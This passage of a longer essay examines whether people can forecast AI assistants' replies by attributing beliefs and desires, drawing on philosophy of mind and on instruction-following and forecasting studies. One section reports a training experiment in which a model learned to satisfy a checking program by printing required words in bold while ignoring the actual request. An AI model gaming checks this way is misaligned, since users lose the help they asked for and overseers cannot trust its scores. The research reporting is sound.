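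People can also fail to imagine their own reactions. Shaun Nichols and colleagues gave some people a lottery ticket and let others choose one, then offered to buy the tickets back. Those who had chosen wanted $6.29 on average, compared with $1.60 for those who had not. Observers who watched a video of one situation or the other predicted $4.62 for the choosers and $3.47 for the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. Accurate simulation should have produced a gap closer to the real one, so Nichols and colleagues took this as evidence against simulation theory. Anyone who predicts an assistant's answer by asking "what would I say?" is using a method that can fail even for other people.

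Forecasters might instead work out what a good answer would be and expect the assistant to give it. In *Reading people or reading minds?*, a short summary of her book, Andrews lists a similar idea among the ways young children might predict people without understanding belief. A child who knows someone's goal and assumes they will pursue it sensibly can often predict what they will do. For the dinner request, the forecaster would ask which reply best achieves the goal of feeding two people with one pan, and would arrive at the same six expectations.

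### The case for attributing beliefs

Defenders of the traditional view can appeal to Grice's pattern, in which the hearer works out what the speaker must be thinking. This suggests that people can't even understand a request without attributing thoughts to the person who made it. Andrews replies that children under three understand what people say to them, although they do not yet show much understanding of belief. A little girl whose father says "I'm going to chase you!" expects him to chase her, and she doesn't have to consider what he believes. Andrews thus weakens the Gricean argument but concedes something to it, because the girl's expectation still depends on recognising that her father is an agent, unlike a tape recorder that plays the same words.

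In his review of Andrews's *Do Apes Read Minds?*, Van Leeuwen (2013) suspects that her simpler methods of prediction depend on attributing beliefs after all. Andrews says that anyone looking for a cyclist after a long ride should try the kitchen, because cyclists come home thirsty. Van Leeuwen points out that this works only if the cyclist knows where the kitchen is. If not, he would expect the cyclist to ask or look around. He thinks forecasters may quickly and unknowingly keep track of what other people know, even when they seem to be predicting from the situation alone.

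Some evidence suggests that people don't attribute beliefs automatically. Andrews cites experiments by Ian Apperly and colleagues, who found that adults took longer to answer questions about what someone believed than about where an object was, unless they had been told to keep track of the belief. This counts against people monitoring beliefs all the time, but they could still do so when a prediction depends on it. Van Leeuwen concludes only that the question remains open. He also notes that Andrews's wider case about apes requires only that people sometimes predict without attributing beliefs.

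It is also unclear whether attributing beliefs makes forecasts more accurate. Andrews describes a study in which Wilson and LaFleur asked students to predict whether they would act in a friendly way towards another student. Those who first had to think about their reasons were more confident in their predictions but less accurate. She suggests that people settle on the first plausible set of reasons and then look for evidence to support it. But these students were predicting their own behaviour, so the study is only indirect evidence about predicting someone else, let alone an assistant.

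Andrews accepts that people may need to consider beliefs when someone behaves strangely. Suppose the assistant suggests a beef stew late in a long conversation about dinners. The recipe script can't explain this. A user who thinks "it has forgotten about my flatmate" can predict that the next suggestion may also contain coriander, and that one reminder will probably fix both problems. Someone who knows how the software works could make the same forecast from the design stance. Frankish explains that the software sends the earlier conversation back to the model with each new message, but only up to a certain length, so the model may no longer receive the messages about the flatmate.

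### Requests that rest on a false belief

For the original dinner request, all these methods lead to much the same forecast, so you can't tell from a correct forecast which one the forecaster used. Psychologists faced the same problem with children and dealt with it by testing predictions about people who are mistaken. In a typical test, a child watches a puppet put chocolate in a cupboard. Someone moves the chocolate while the puppet is away, and the child has to say where the puppet will look. Three-year-olds tend to say where the chocolate really is. Most children start to answer correctly at about four.

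A user can be mistaken in the same way. Suppose they write, "There's half a jar of passata in the fridge. What can I make with it?" Their flatmate, reading over their shoulder, knows that she finished the passata last night. If she predicts the answer from what the assistant believes, she will expect a recipe with passata, since the assistant has no information beyond the message. If she imagines her own answer without adjusting for what she knows, she will make the three-year-old's mistake and expect the assistant to mention that the jar is empty. She will also predict wrongly if she works out the best answer for what is actually in the fridge.

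The script "the assistant uses the ingredients in the message" also predicts passata. Andrews explains success in the chocolate test with a similar rule, that people look for things where they left them. Van Leeuwen objects that this rule doesn't fit every version of the test. In some versions for infants, an experimenter's hand moves the object, and the person never leaves it anywhere. The hand sometimes moves it while the person is watching and sometimes while they are away, and infants still seem to expect the person to look where that person last saw it. Van Leeuwen thinks attributing false beliefs is the only concise explanation for success across so many versions.

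His strategy of varying the test until the simple rule fails also works for assistants. Suppose the user writes, "My flatmate is vegetarian, so give me a pasta dish with lots of Parmesan." Cheesemakers traditionally make Parmesan with rennet from calves' stomachs, so strict vegetarians avoid it. The ingredient script predicts a Parmesan recipe with no comment. A forecaster who attributes beliefs will expect a warning or a different cheese. They will reason that the assistant probably "knows" about rennet, because people have written a great deal about it, and that it "wants" the flatmate to be able to eat the meal.

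| How the forecaster proceeds | The passata is gone | Parmesan for a vegetarian |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes beliefs and desires to the assistant | Recipe with passata | Warning or substitute |
| Applies the ingredient script | Recipe with passata | Recipe with Parmesan, no warning |
| Imagines their own answer without adjusting | Remark that the jar is empty | Warning only if the forecaster knows about rennet |
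| Works out the best answer given the facts | Dish without passata | Warning or substitute |

Only the forecaster who attributes beliefs expects passata in one reply and a warning in the other. An experimenter could therefore use pairs of requests like these to compare the methods. A forecaster who prefers scripts could add a rule that the assistant corrects users' mistakes, but would then wrongly predict a correction about the passata. They would have to limit the rule to mistakes the assistant has the information to spot. Van Leeuwen could fairly say that this rule still attributes knowledge to the assistant. Andrews could answer that it refers only to the message and to what people have commonly written. Once the rule is that detailed, both sides make the same forecasts and disagree only about whether to call the information a belief.

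After attributing beliefs to the assistant, the forecaster still has to choose the right desires. An assistant that "wants" the flatmate to be able to eat the dinner will mention the rennet, but one that "wants" above all to please the user may give the Parmesan recipe without mentioning the rennet.

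## How often assistants respond as a cooperative reader would

Forecasters usually predict that an assistant will do what the user asked, whatever desires they attribute to it. Someone who always predicts this will be right exactly as often as the assistant complies, so the compliance rate is a direct test of the argument's second premise. Researchers have mostly measured this rate with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test requests with a rule for scoring the replies.

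### Scoring a reply by program

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced the IFEval benchmark in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. It has 541 requests, each with one or more of 25 kinds of condition. They used only conditions that a short program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas, because people often disagree about whether a reply has, for example, "a funny tone".

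One IFEval request asks who built the first artificial ice rink, and tells the model to give the name, location and year in fewer than 487 words. The sample reply gives John Gamgee, London and 1876, and passes because the program counts fewer than 487 words. A reply naming the wrong person would also have passed, so IFEval tests content forecasts and not correctness forecasts. This item is also a weak test of whether the limit affected the reply, since hardly anyone would need 487 words to answer the question. The score doesn't subtract replies that would have passed without the instruction.

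Another request asks for a funny name for a new time zone. The sample reply suggests "Timey-Wimey 5:28" and then adds four more names. Zhou and colleagues present this reply as a pass because it meets the conditions the program checks, but a user who wanted one name might disagree.

The program can also be too strict. If the user asks for an email that ends "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that line in bold, the reply fails a simple text comparison because of the asterisks that mark bold type. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculated a second, looser score that also counts a reply as correct if it passes after the program removes such marks or the first or last line. The looser score can pass a reply that was too long.

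On the strict score, GPT-4 met 83.6% of the conditions in late 2023. It met every condition in 76.9% of the requests, a more useful figure for someone who needs the whole reply to be right. PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, met 55.8% of the conditions and met every condition in 43.1% of the requests. The looser scoring raised each figure by only two to four percentage points.

### Familiar and unfamiliar conditions

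Scores on IFEval rose quickly. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models with only two billion weights already scored above 80%. Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that models had learned IFEval's 25 kinds of condition rather than how to follow instructions in general. At least one developer had openly used IFEval's list of conditions to generate training examples.

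IFBench tests models on 58 new kinds of condition, such as writing two statements for every question or mentioning at least a given number of different people. Each of its 300 prompts adds one or two of these conditions to a request that a real person had made to a chatbot, and people checked that the conditions suited the request. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%. Tülu 3, a small open model, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench.

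Some of that gap must come from difficulty, because Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately included hard conditions. Their training experiments separate the two causes better. In one, they trained a model on conditions such as "at most 30 sentences", with limits between 20 and 40, and tested it on limits between 1 and 20. It consistently scored lower than a model trained on the same range as the test. A forecaster who thinks the assistant understands "at most 30 sentences" has no reason to expect trouble with "at most 15", except that a shorter answer may be harder to write. A forecaster who takes the design stance can predict the problem more easily, since the training never used a limit below 20.

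But the models could also follow some kinds of condition they had not been trained on. A version of Tülu 3 rose from about 25% to about 45% on IFBench after training on IFEval's kinds of condition and 29 others that don't appear in IFBench. Leaving out all training on capital letters, or all training on formatting, barely changed the model's score on IFEval.

Scores have risen a good deal since then. In the *IFBench Benchmark* ranking by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, xAI's Grok 4.3 is first with 83.3%. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar conditions has narrowed but not closed. LLM Stats, a site that collects scores, lists Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B at 95.0% on IFEval and 76.5% on *IFBench*.

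Assistants also differ widely. In May 2026, Ai2, the institute behind IFBench, published results showing GPT-5.5 at 75.9% and three leading Claude models between 54.3% and 58.6%. One of the three, Claude Opus 4.7, was only slightly behind GPT-5.5 on the testing company's index of general ability. Declan Jackson, who works for that company, thinks developers put more effort into training for coding and the use of software tools, and that this rarely makes models better at following complicated instructions. So a forecaster can't assume that a more capable assistant will follow instructions more reliably. A forecaster who always expected compliance on IFBench would have been right about five times in six for the best Grok model and little more than half the time for Claude.

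### When a model keeps to the letter of a request

A cooperative person follows instructions in order to help the speaker achieve their goal. IFEval and IFBench don't measure whether a reply serves that goal. In the example of the vegetarian flatmate and the single pan, most people would expect six things from the reply, but the user stated only that it shouldn't list options. A high score on stated conditions is weak evidence about whether an assistant would meet the other five expectations.

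Pyatkin and colleagues studied what happens when a model learns only to satisfy a checking program. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many replies, a program checks each one, and training makes the kinds that pass more probable. One test request asks how much a flower shop should cut its prices to make the most profit. It also asks for at least 972 words, six highlighted sections, five uses of "interview" and the words "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The trained model repeatedly printed the required words in bold and didn't address the flower shop.

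This case was extreme, but the problem was general. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 to rate how well replies answered the underlying request, ignoring the extra conditions, and it rated the model's replies lower after the training than before. When the researchers added a reward for general quality, the trained model recovered most of what it had lost on a separate test of helpfulness, but its IFBench score fell back to 30%, not far above where it had started.

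Models differ in what they do when a condition gets in the way of the task. If a user asks for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice, many models write a usable recipe and break the rule. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct tends to keep the rule and write a less usable recipe. A forecaster who assumes only that a model wants to help can't tell which to expect. A person might do either, or ask whether the user was serious.

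### Several conditions at once

How often a model meets a single condition depends heavily on the condition. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, by now an old model, succeeded every time when the only condition was to include a title or avoid commas, and 95% of the time when it had to avoid certain words. It succeeded 73% of the time when it had to write a set number of sentences and 62% when it had to meet a specific character count. A forecaster who knows that language models are bad at counting will therefore do better than one who expects the model to perform like a competent, careful writer.

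An assistant is less likely to meet every expectation about a reply than to meet any one of them. If it has a 95% chance of meeting each of the six expectations about the dinner, and the failures are independent, it has only a 74% chance of meeting all six (0.95⁶). Failures probably come in clusters, which would make the true chance higher.

Adding instructions also makes a model less likely to follow each one. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) reports that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's instruction-following rate fell from 88% with two instructions to 66% with ten. Using software to revise the finished reply against the ten instructions raised the rate by at most four percentage points.

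Daniel Jaroslawicz and colleagues went much further in the IFScale experiment, giving 20 models between 10 and 500 words to include in a single reply. According to the summary in *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), the strongest models' performance held steady up to a certain number of instructions and then declined sharply. Everyday requests rarely come with hundreds of conditions, but a business that builds an assistant into its product may give it pages of rules. *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark of instructions for assistants that carry out tasks, found that models rarely follow very long instructions perfectly.

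### One request spread over several messages

People often leave details out of a request and add them later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this affects the answers models give. The study took 600 requests from existing benchmarks and split each into small pieces. For example, one school maths problem asks how long Jay will need to make 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and later messages give his speed, his target and the melting rate. A second language model plays the user and reveals at most one fact at a time.

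Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and eight melt, leaving a net gain of 12, so reaching 60 takes five hours. An assistant that answers before it receives the fact about melting would say three hours, and has to abandon that answer to get the right one.

The researchers compared these conversations with two kinds of single message. One was the original request, and the other listed all the split pieces as bullet points, to check whether the rewording alone did any harm. They tested 15 models and ran each request ten times in each form. These are the average scores out of 100 for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models they tested:

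| Task | Original request | All pieces in one message | Pieces spread over messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Querying a database | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Choosing software commands | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Captioning a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summarising documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Every model did worse on every task when the information arrived gradually, with scores falling by an average of 39% from those on the original request. Most of the drop came from inconsistency. The best runs were only about 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points for a typical request. Removing most of the randomness in the models' word choice made single-message replies much more consistent but did little for the split conversations. A forecaster therefore can't be confident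 that the assistant will succeed or that it will fail, even on a request it has already answered correctly once.

Real users rarely give exactly one fact per message, as the simulated user did, but in a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a request into just two messages was enough to cause the problem. The simulated user also stayed on topic and always supplied every fact eventually, which probably made the task easier. The scoring was generous too, because an assistant could answer after every message and received credit for its best attempt (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026, the conference version of the paper).

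Newer models have the same problem to a lesser degree. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team found a drop of 33% when they repeated the test, though some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran an independent version with five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores fell by 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The newest models' losses were smaller than GPT-4o's but still large enough to matter when predicting success.

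Other studies have found performance declines in more natural conversations. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the first question and 59.0 by the third. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 fell only from 74.7% to 68.6% by the second follow-up. Both studies use different questions at each turn, so the later ones may have been harder. In *ToolTurns*, the judging model also lacked access to some of the evidence from earlier in the conversation. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) avoids comparing different questions by pairing each conversation with a single message that makes the same request. It found that leading models do worse when users clarify, reject or revise what they asked for.

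Li and colleagues tested whether the assistant's own earlier replies were the cause. They took finished conversations, replaced every assistant reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last reply again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these changes were probably due to chance, because repeating similar replays didn't always give the same result. The average improvement was about the same when they repeated "Acknowledged" to match the length of the original replies, so it didn't come only from shortening the conversation.

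People also become attached to their first answer, so this behaviour may seem familiar to someone who takes the intentional stance. A forecaster who has seen Jay's assistant say "three hours", and who knows that assistants have this weakness, can reasonably lower the odds that it will reach five. Someone who knows only what the user has asked for would still expect a helpful partner to put the facts together.

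### Asking for the missing information

A cooperative person who heard only "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" would ask for more information. Laban and colleagues classified each assistant reply in their conversations as an attempted answer or one of six other types, including a request for clarification. In early trials, assistants asked about specific missing facts so often that the researchers had the simulated user choose its next message to fit the question. But assistants also tended to give complete answers too soon and invent the missing details. Models that write out their reasoning before replying did no better, and their longer replies left more room for assumptions.

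So it is hard to predict whether an assistant will ask a clarifying question or guess. The researchers told the assistants nothing about the kind of conversation they were in, and acknowledged that an instruction to ask questions would probably have changed the results. Asking is also not always cooperative. An assistant can reasonably guess that a "lighter" cake recipe means one lower in calories, because the user can read the reply and correct it. But it needs to ask when a maths problem is missing all its numbers, because any guess would be useless.

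Early guesses probably do the most harm to people who find it hard to say everything at once. They can recover some of the loss by repeating themselves. When the simulated user restated all the facts in a final message, GPT-4o's average score on four of the tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, compared with 93.0 when it received the original request at the start. The Decoder reports that the researchers advise asking the assistant to summarize everything requested so far, then pasting the summary into a new conversation.

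### The same request in different words

Two requests that mean the same thing give a rational agent the same reasons to act, so someone using the intentional stance will make the same forecast for both. If the assistant handles one and fails at the other, one forecast is wrong, and thinking harder about what the assistant believes and wants would not have shown which. Sensitivity to wording therefore counts against the stance, whereas an assistant that failed equally often at both would only be less capable than the forecaster thought.

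Laban and colleagues' bullet-point requests provide a test of cooperative reading, since they contain the same information as the originals in different words and a different layout. On average, models kept 95.1% of their original scores on these requests, while the smaller models kept between 86% and 92%.

Some individual scores changed more than the averages did. A 70-billion-weight Llama model scored 72.0 on the original coding requests and 52.7 when they were reworded as bullet points. With the same kind of rewording, Claude 3.7 Sonnet dropped from 93.9 to 81.5 on database queries but rose from 45.6 to 53.3 on table captions. Someone who considered only what the requests meant could not have predicted that bullet points would make one task harder and the other easier. The rewording may have lost some meaning, but that wouldn't explain why some scores rose.

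How much these differences matter depends on how much accuracy a forecaster loses by ignoring them. Suppose half of the Llama model's coding requests arrive in each form. A forecaster who ignores the wording and gives every request a 62% chance of success will have a Brier score only about 0.009 worse than someone who knows both success rates. That loss is small enough to accept, much like treating the stray dots in Dennett's pictures as noise. By the same calculation, ignoring whether GPT-4.1 received a database request in one message or several would worsen the score by about 0.055. This is harder to dismiss, since the assistant has the same facts by the end of the conversation either way.

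Benchmark scores can also depend on how a request is phrased. Zhou and colleagues varied the phrasing in IFEval because they worried that a model might follow an instruction well only in one wording. A pass on one wording is weaker evidence than passes on several of what the assistant will do when someone else asks for the same thing.

### Test items and ordinary requests

These figures don't measure how often assistants do what people ordinarily expect. Benchmark designers choose items that separate good models from bad ones, so they leave out much of what nearly every assistant gets right. They also favour requests whose results a program can check. A program can easily count sentences, which is hard for a language model, but it is very hard to check automatically whether an assistant has followed an ordinary request like "make it sound less annoyed". Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge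 that many conditions people really use have no simple check, and that some of their own may seem contrived. IFBench's requests come from real users, but the researchers added the test conditions themselves.

So assistants probably comply with everyday requests that have a few familiar conditions more often than they comply with IFBench's instructions. The dinner request requires no counting, and recipe writers routinely follow most of its conditions, such as leaving out meat.

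Some benchmarks come closer to measuring what users care about by having people or language models judge the replies. *LIFT* (2026) describes several, including InFoBench, which breaks 500 requests into 2,250 yes-or-no questions, some of them about content, and AdvancedIF, which uses criteria written by experts. A judge with such a list could check whether the flatmate can eat the meal. But someone has to decide what belongs on the list, and the judge can make mistakes that a word-counting program would not.

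Benchmarks can also make assistants look better than they are. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that testing Apertus, an open language model, by hand repeatedly turned up failures that the developers' benchmarks had missed, including poor instruction following over several messages. Most complaints about the previous version were about replies that broke down in long conversations, especially when the user switched languages, and none of the developers' benchmarks had measured that.

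## How accurately people and belief-based models forecast responses

Compliance rates measure how often people would be right if they always predicted that the assistant would do as asked. People's real forecasts vary more, and researchers have asked some people to make predictions, then compared these with what a model did. Some of these experiments asked people to forecast whether the model's answer would be correct, and others asked them to forecast its content. The argument's second premise is mainly about forecasts of content. Someone who is bad at guessing which sums an assistant will get wrong can still know that it will answer a sum with a number.

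### Guessing whether the answer will be right

*A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) is a game in which players see a question, such as "What is the capital of France?", and enter the probability that GPT-4 will answer it correctly. Probabilities make overconfidence visible. Measured by the Brier score, a player who gives 99% for a question that GPT-4 gets wrong has a squared error of 0.98, while one who gives 70% has an error of 0.49. Carlini had the impression that most people who speak confidently about what language models can't do don't know what current models can do. He warns players that the game is dated because it covers GPT-4 as it was at launch.

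People who know nothing about a particular AI system seem to expect it to beat them. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, gave 203 people 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, participants estimated their own score and the score of either another person or an "AI system". The third of participants who never learned the true scores put the AI an average of 3.0 points above themselves and the other person 0.8 points above.

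The remaining participants saw the true scores after every set and made most of their adjustments within the first four to six sets. Kelly and colleagues had chosen language models whose scores roughly matched those of the human partners on each topic. After all 16 sets, participants still rated the high-scoring AI about 0.6 points above the high-scoring person. They also expected the AI's performance to vary less from topic to topic.

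An estimate of nine out of twelve doesn't help a user decide which nine answers to trust. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make that kind of judgement. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these before-and-after estimates, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law and literature to puzzles meant to be hard for language models.

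People didn't change their estimate for most randomly chosen pairs of questions. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and used more of those in the survey. The changes were regular enough that, given one pair that had changed people's estimates and one that hadn't, BERT correctly identified which was which about 81% of the time.

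People's judgements can follow a regular pattern and still be wrong. Llama-2 70B, a language model from 2023, correctly worked out one footballer's position after several players had swapped, then failed an almost identical question. In another case, it calculated an economic quantity correctly but got a line of basic arithmetic wrong. People who had seen the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right, though it failed. Their added confidence would probably have been justified if a person had given the first answer.

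Vafa and colleagues use an invented example to show how such errors could make a more capable model less useful. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A user who notices that the broader model is good at calculus may give it every kind of maths problem, including single-variable problems it can't solve. The user gives the narrower model only arithmetic, so it gets everything right.

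To look for this effect in eight real models, the researchers scored people's expectations with a formula:

score = y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model's answer was right and 0 if it wasn't, and b is the probability people would have given to the answer being right. The weight α sets how much a wrong answer matters. With α = 1, the formula describes a user who relies on the model whenever they think it has at least a 50% chance of being right, and with α = 99 that threshold rises to 99%. Vafa and colleagues averaged the scores and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1.

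GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight models for the 50% user, at 0.569, and the lowest for the 99% user, at 0.379. The other seven scored between 0.381 and 0.392 for the 99% user, so GPT-4 came last by a tiny margin. That ranking also doesn't record anyone's decisions, because BERT supplied the values of b and nobody chose questions for GPT-4 to answer. The low scores are more informative than the ranking. When α is 99, nearly all the weight falls on questions that the model got wrong, so the scores near 0.38 mean that people would have given each of the eight models a little over a 60% chance of getting those questions right.

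One likely reason is that people judge difficulty by human standards. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) reports that Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found that people apply human notions of difficulty and ability to language models, which those notions don't fit. For example, someone may wrongly expect the cooking times in an assistant's recipe to work because a good cook could easily work them out.

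### Predicting what an assistant will choose

An experiment by He and colleagues tested content forecasts. In January 2025, 300 people in the United States made nine economic choices using tokens worth small amounts of real money. They then predicted the average choice, for each problem, of an AI chatbot that had been given the same problems and told to choose for a busy human user. The chatbot was GPT-4o, but participants didn't know that. They earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the chatbot's average choice.

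These are the average results for seven of the nine problems:

| Problem | People's own choice | People's prediction | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens bet out of 200, with a 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times as many | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Smallest payment in 60 days they would prefer to 150 tokens in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 |
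| Tokens given to a stranger out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same, when the stranger receives double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guess at two-thirds of the average guess, from 0 to 100 | 51 | 49 | 24 |

In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. He and colleagues measure this with a relative accuracy score:

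r = 1 − |P − Y| / (|P − Y| + |P − X|)

P is the average prediction, Y is GPT-4o's average choice and X is the average human choice. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction equal to the human average scores 0. For the gift out of 100 tokens, the prediction was 17.3 tokens from GPT-4o's average and 4.4 from the human average, which gives a score of 0.20, the highest. The lowest score was 0.08.

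The score ignores direction, which matters for the first bet. People expected GPT-4o to bet slightly more than they themselves did, but it bet far less. Their prediction still scored 0.15. In the other eight problems, they correctly guessed the direction in which GPT-4o would differ from people, but the difference they predicted was at most about a fifth of the actual difference. Predicting the human average would have been nearly as accurate on those eight problems and more accurate on the first bet.

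Participants also tended to predict that the chatbot would choose as they had. In the simplest giving problem, someone who gave away ten tokens more than average predicted that GPT-4o would give about 3.5 tokens more than other participants predicted. The researchers also included a giving problem that nobody had faced before, in case participants were just repeating answers they remembered giving. More generous people again predicted a more generous chatbot.

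People also project their own preferences when predicting other people's choices. In September 2025, another 300 people made the same choices and predicted what other participants would choose. On average, they projected their own preferences slightly more than the first group had onto GPT-4o, but their average predictions were much more accurate. For example, they expected people to cooperate 56% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, and the true rate was 55%. Participants who used AI more didn't predict GPT-4o's choices any better.

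These results are evidence against the view that people can predict an assistant's preferences in general, but they are weaker evidence about everyday requests. Taking the intentional stance requires knowing what the user wants, and the chatbot's instructions didn't indicate whether this user was cautious or generous. By contrast, the user who mentions a vegetarian flatmate and a single pan has ruled out most of the possible replies. The researchers also had GPT-4o, now an old model, answer without writing out any reasoning.

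He et al. accept that newer models may make choices closer to what people expect, but they think self-projection will be harder to get rid of. If people with different tastes each expect the assistant to share their own, most of them will be wrong whatever it chooses. In the dinner example, self-projection would affect a forecast of curry much more than a forecast of a meatless dish.

### Explanations raise confidence more than accuracy

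An assistant's explanations of its answers might help people predict what it will say next. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested this with 28 volunteers. Each volunteer saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer to it and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. This was a content forecast, because the instructions were to predict GPT-4's answer rather than give their own. A prediction was correct if it matched GPT-4's answer, even if that answer was wrong.

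The follow-up questions were of seven types. For three of them, a language model (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 3.3) wrote a variation on the original question. The other four, which Hong and Roth based on Grice's maxims, replaced a quantity word, swapped a key term for a related one, added background facts, or changed something the question took for granted.

| Type of follow-up | Example | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
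|---|---|---|---|
| New quantity word | "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?" | 82% | 84% |
| Added facts | "Is this animal a good pet?" now says that the animal is a large wild tiger | 76% | 82% |
| Related term | A cheetah races a sports car instead of a car | 76% | 80% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | | 58% | 58% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | | 46% | 47% |
| Changed assumption | France has a president instead of a king; would the president visit Berlin? | 36% | 40% |
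| All types | | 61.4% | 63.4% |

A coin flip would get half of these right on average. People did much better than that when the follow-up stayed close to the original, but their notes on their reasoning show that many simply expected GPT-4 to repeat its answer, which requires no view of what the model believes. When the follow-up changed an assumption, people did worse than a coin flip, even with an explanation to read.

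The notes also show when explanations help. One explanation mentioned a programme that gives eligible pupils free or cheap school lunches, and a participant used this to work out GPT-4's answer about how many pupils were guaranteed lunch. At other times the explanation didn't cover the condition that had changed. Explanations could also mislead. After reading one that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, a participant concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one.

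Overall, the explanations raised accuracy by only two percentage points, which could easily be chance in such a small study. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. (Explanations did considerably more for language models that made the same kind of forecast.)

A five-point scale doesn't show what probability people had in mind, but extra confidence could make their forecasts worse. Suppose someone is right 63.4% of the time. If they always give their prediction a 65% chance of being right, their Brier score is about 0.23, slightly better than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%. If a persuasive explanation leads them to say 90% instead, their score rises to 0.30, which is worse than if they had always said 50%.

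### Complicated systems that people can predict

An experiment on another kind of software suggests that people can predict complex programs without technical knowledge, so the complexity of language models may not be why people do badly at these tasks. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that rank posts in a social media feed. Each of 1,250 people saw a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 programs, with no information about how it worked. After some practice with feedback, they predicted which of two new posts the program would rank higher. This is a content forecast, although the programs rank posts rather than write them.

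Popowski and colleagues proposed that people can predict a program if it meets three conditions. Its guiding idea must come easily to mind, it must be a single idea, and people must apply it as the program does. Ranking posts by the share of their punctuation marks that are commas fails the first condition, because hardly anyone would think of it. A program that switches between favouring good and bad writing depending on a post's number of likes fails the second. Ranking posts by likes after adding random noise fails the third.

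Participants were right 85% of the time about programs that met all three conditions and 54% of the time about the rest. Guessing would have given 50%. Accuracy was at least 79.6% for every program that met all three conditions and at most 61.6% for every other program.

Two of the predictable programs used GPT-4o to rate how well written a post was or how factual it sounded. People could predict these ratings much better than they could predict the comma count, even though counting commas is far simpler than running GPT-4o. This was possible because they could judge the writing themselves and expect GPT-4o's ratings to match, without knowing anything about the model's weights.

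If the same conditions apply to assistants, people should forecast well when they and the assistant have the same idea of what would help the user. Doing what the user wants is a familiar idea, and most people would apply it to a vegetarian guest as a competent assistant would. In the study by He and colleagues, participants disagreed with GPT-4o about how much of a user's money to bet. However, Popowski and colleagues' participants had also seen many examples of each program's rankings, and someone trying an assistant for the first time has no such examples.

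About 8% of participants got at least 80% of their predictions right with a theory that had little or nothing to do with the program's real rule. For the program that ranked posts by likes, many people mentioned views, replies or retweets, which tend to rise and fall with likes. A person can therefore predict a system reliably and still be wrong about what drives it, which is a reason for caution when someone explains a successful forecast by saying that the assistant "wanted to help".

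### Inferring a belief from some answers to predict others

Frankish asked ChatGPT about Balzac's wedding, attributed a belief to it based on its answers, and argued that this belief accounted for its other answers. Smolin and Wilder (2026) ran a much stricter version of this test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They inferred how strongly a language model "believes" something from some of its answers, then used that one number to forecast the content of its answers to other questions about the same case.

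The cases came from three domains, with 500 from each. Each medical case is the profile of a real patient who may have chronic kidney disease. Each Werewolf case is the transcript of an unfinished game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. Each social science case is an experiment, and the unknown is which of two conditions produced the higher average result.

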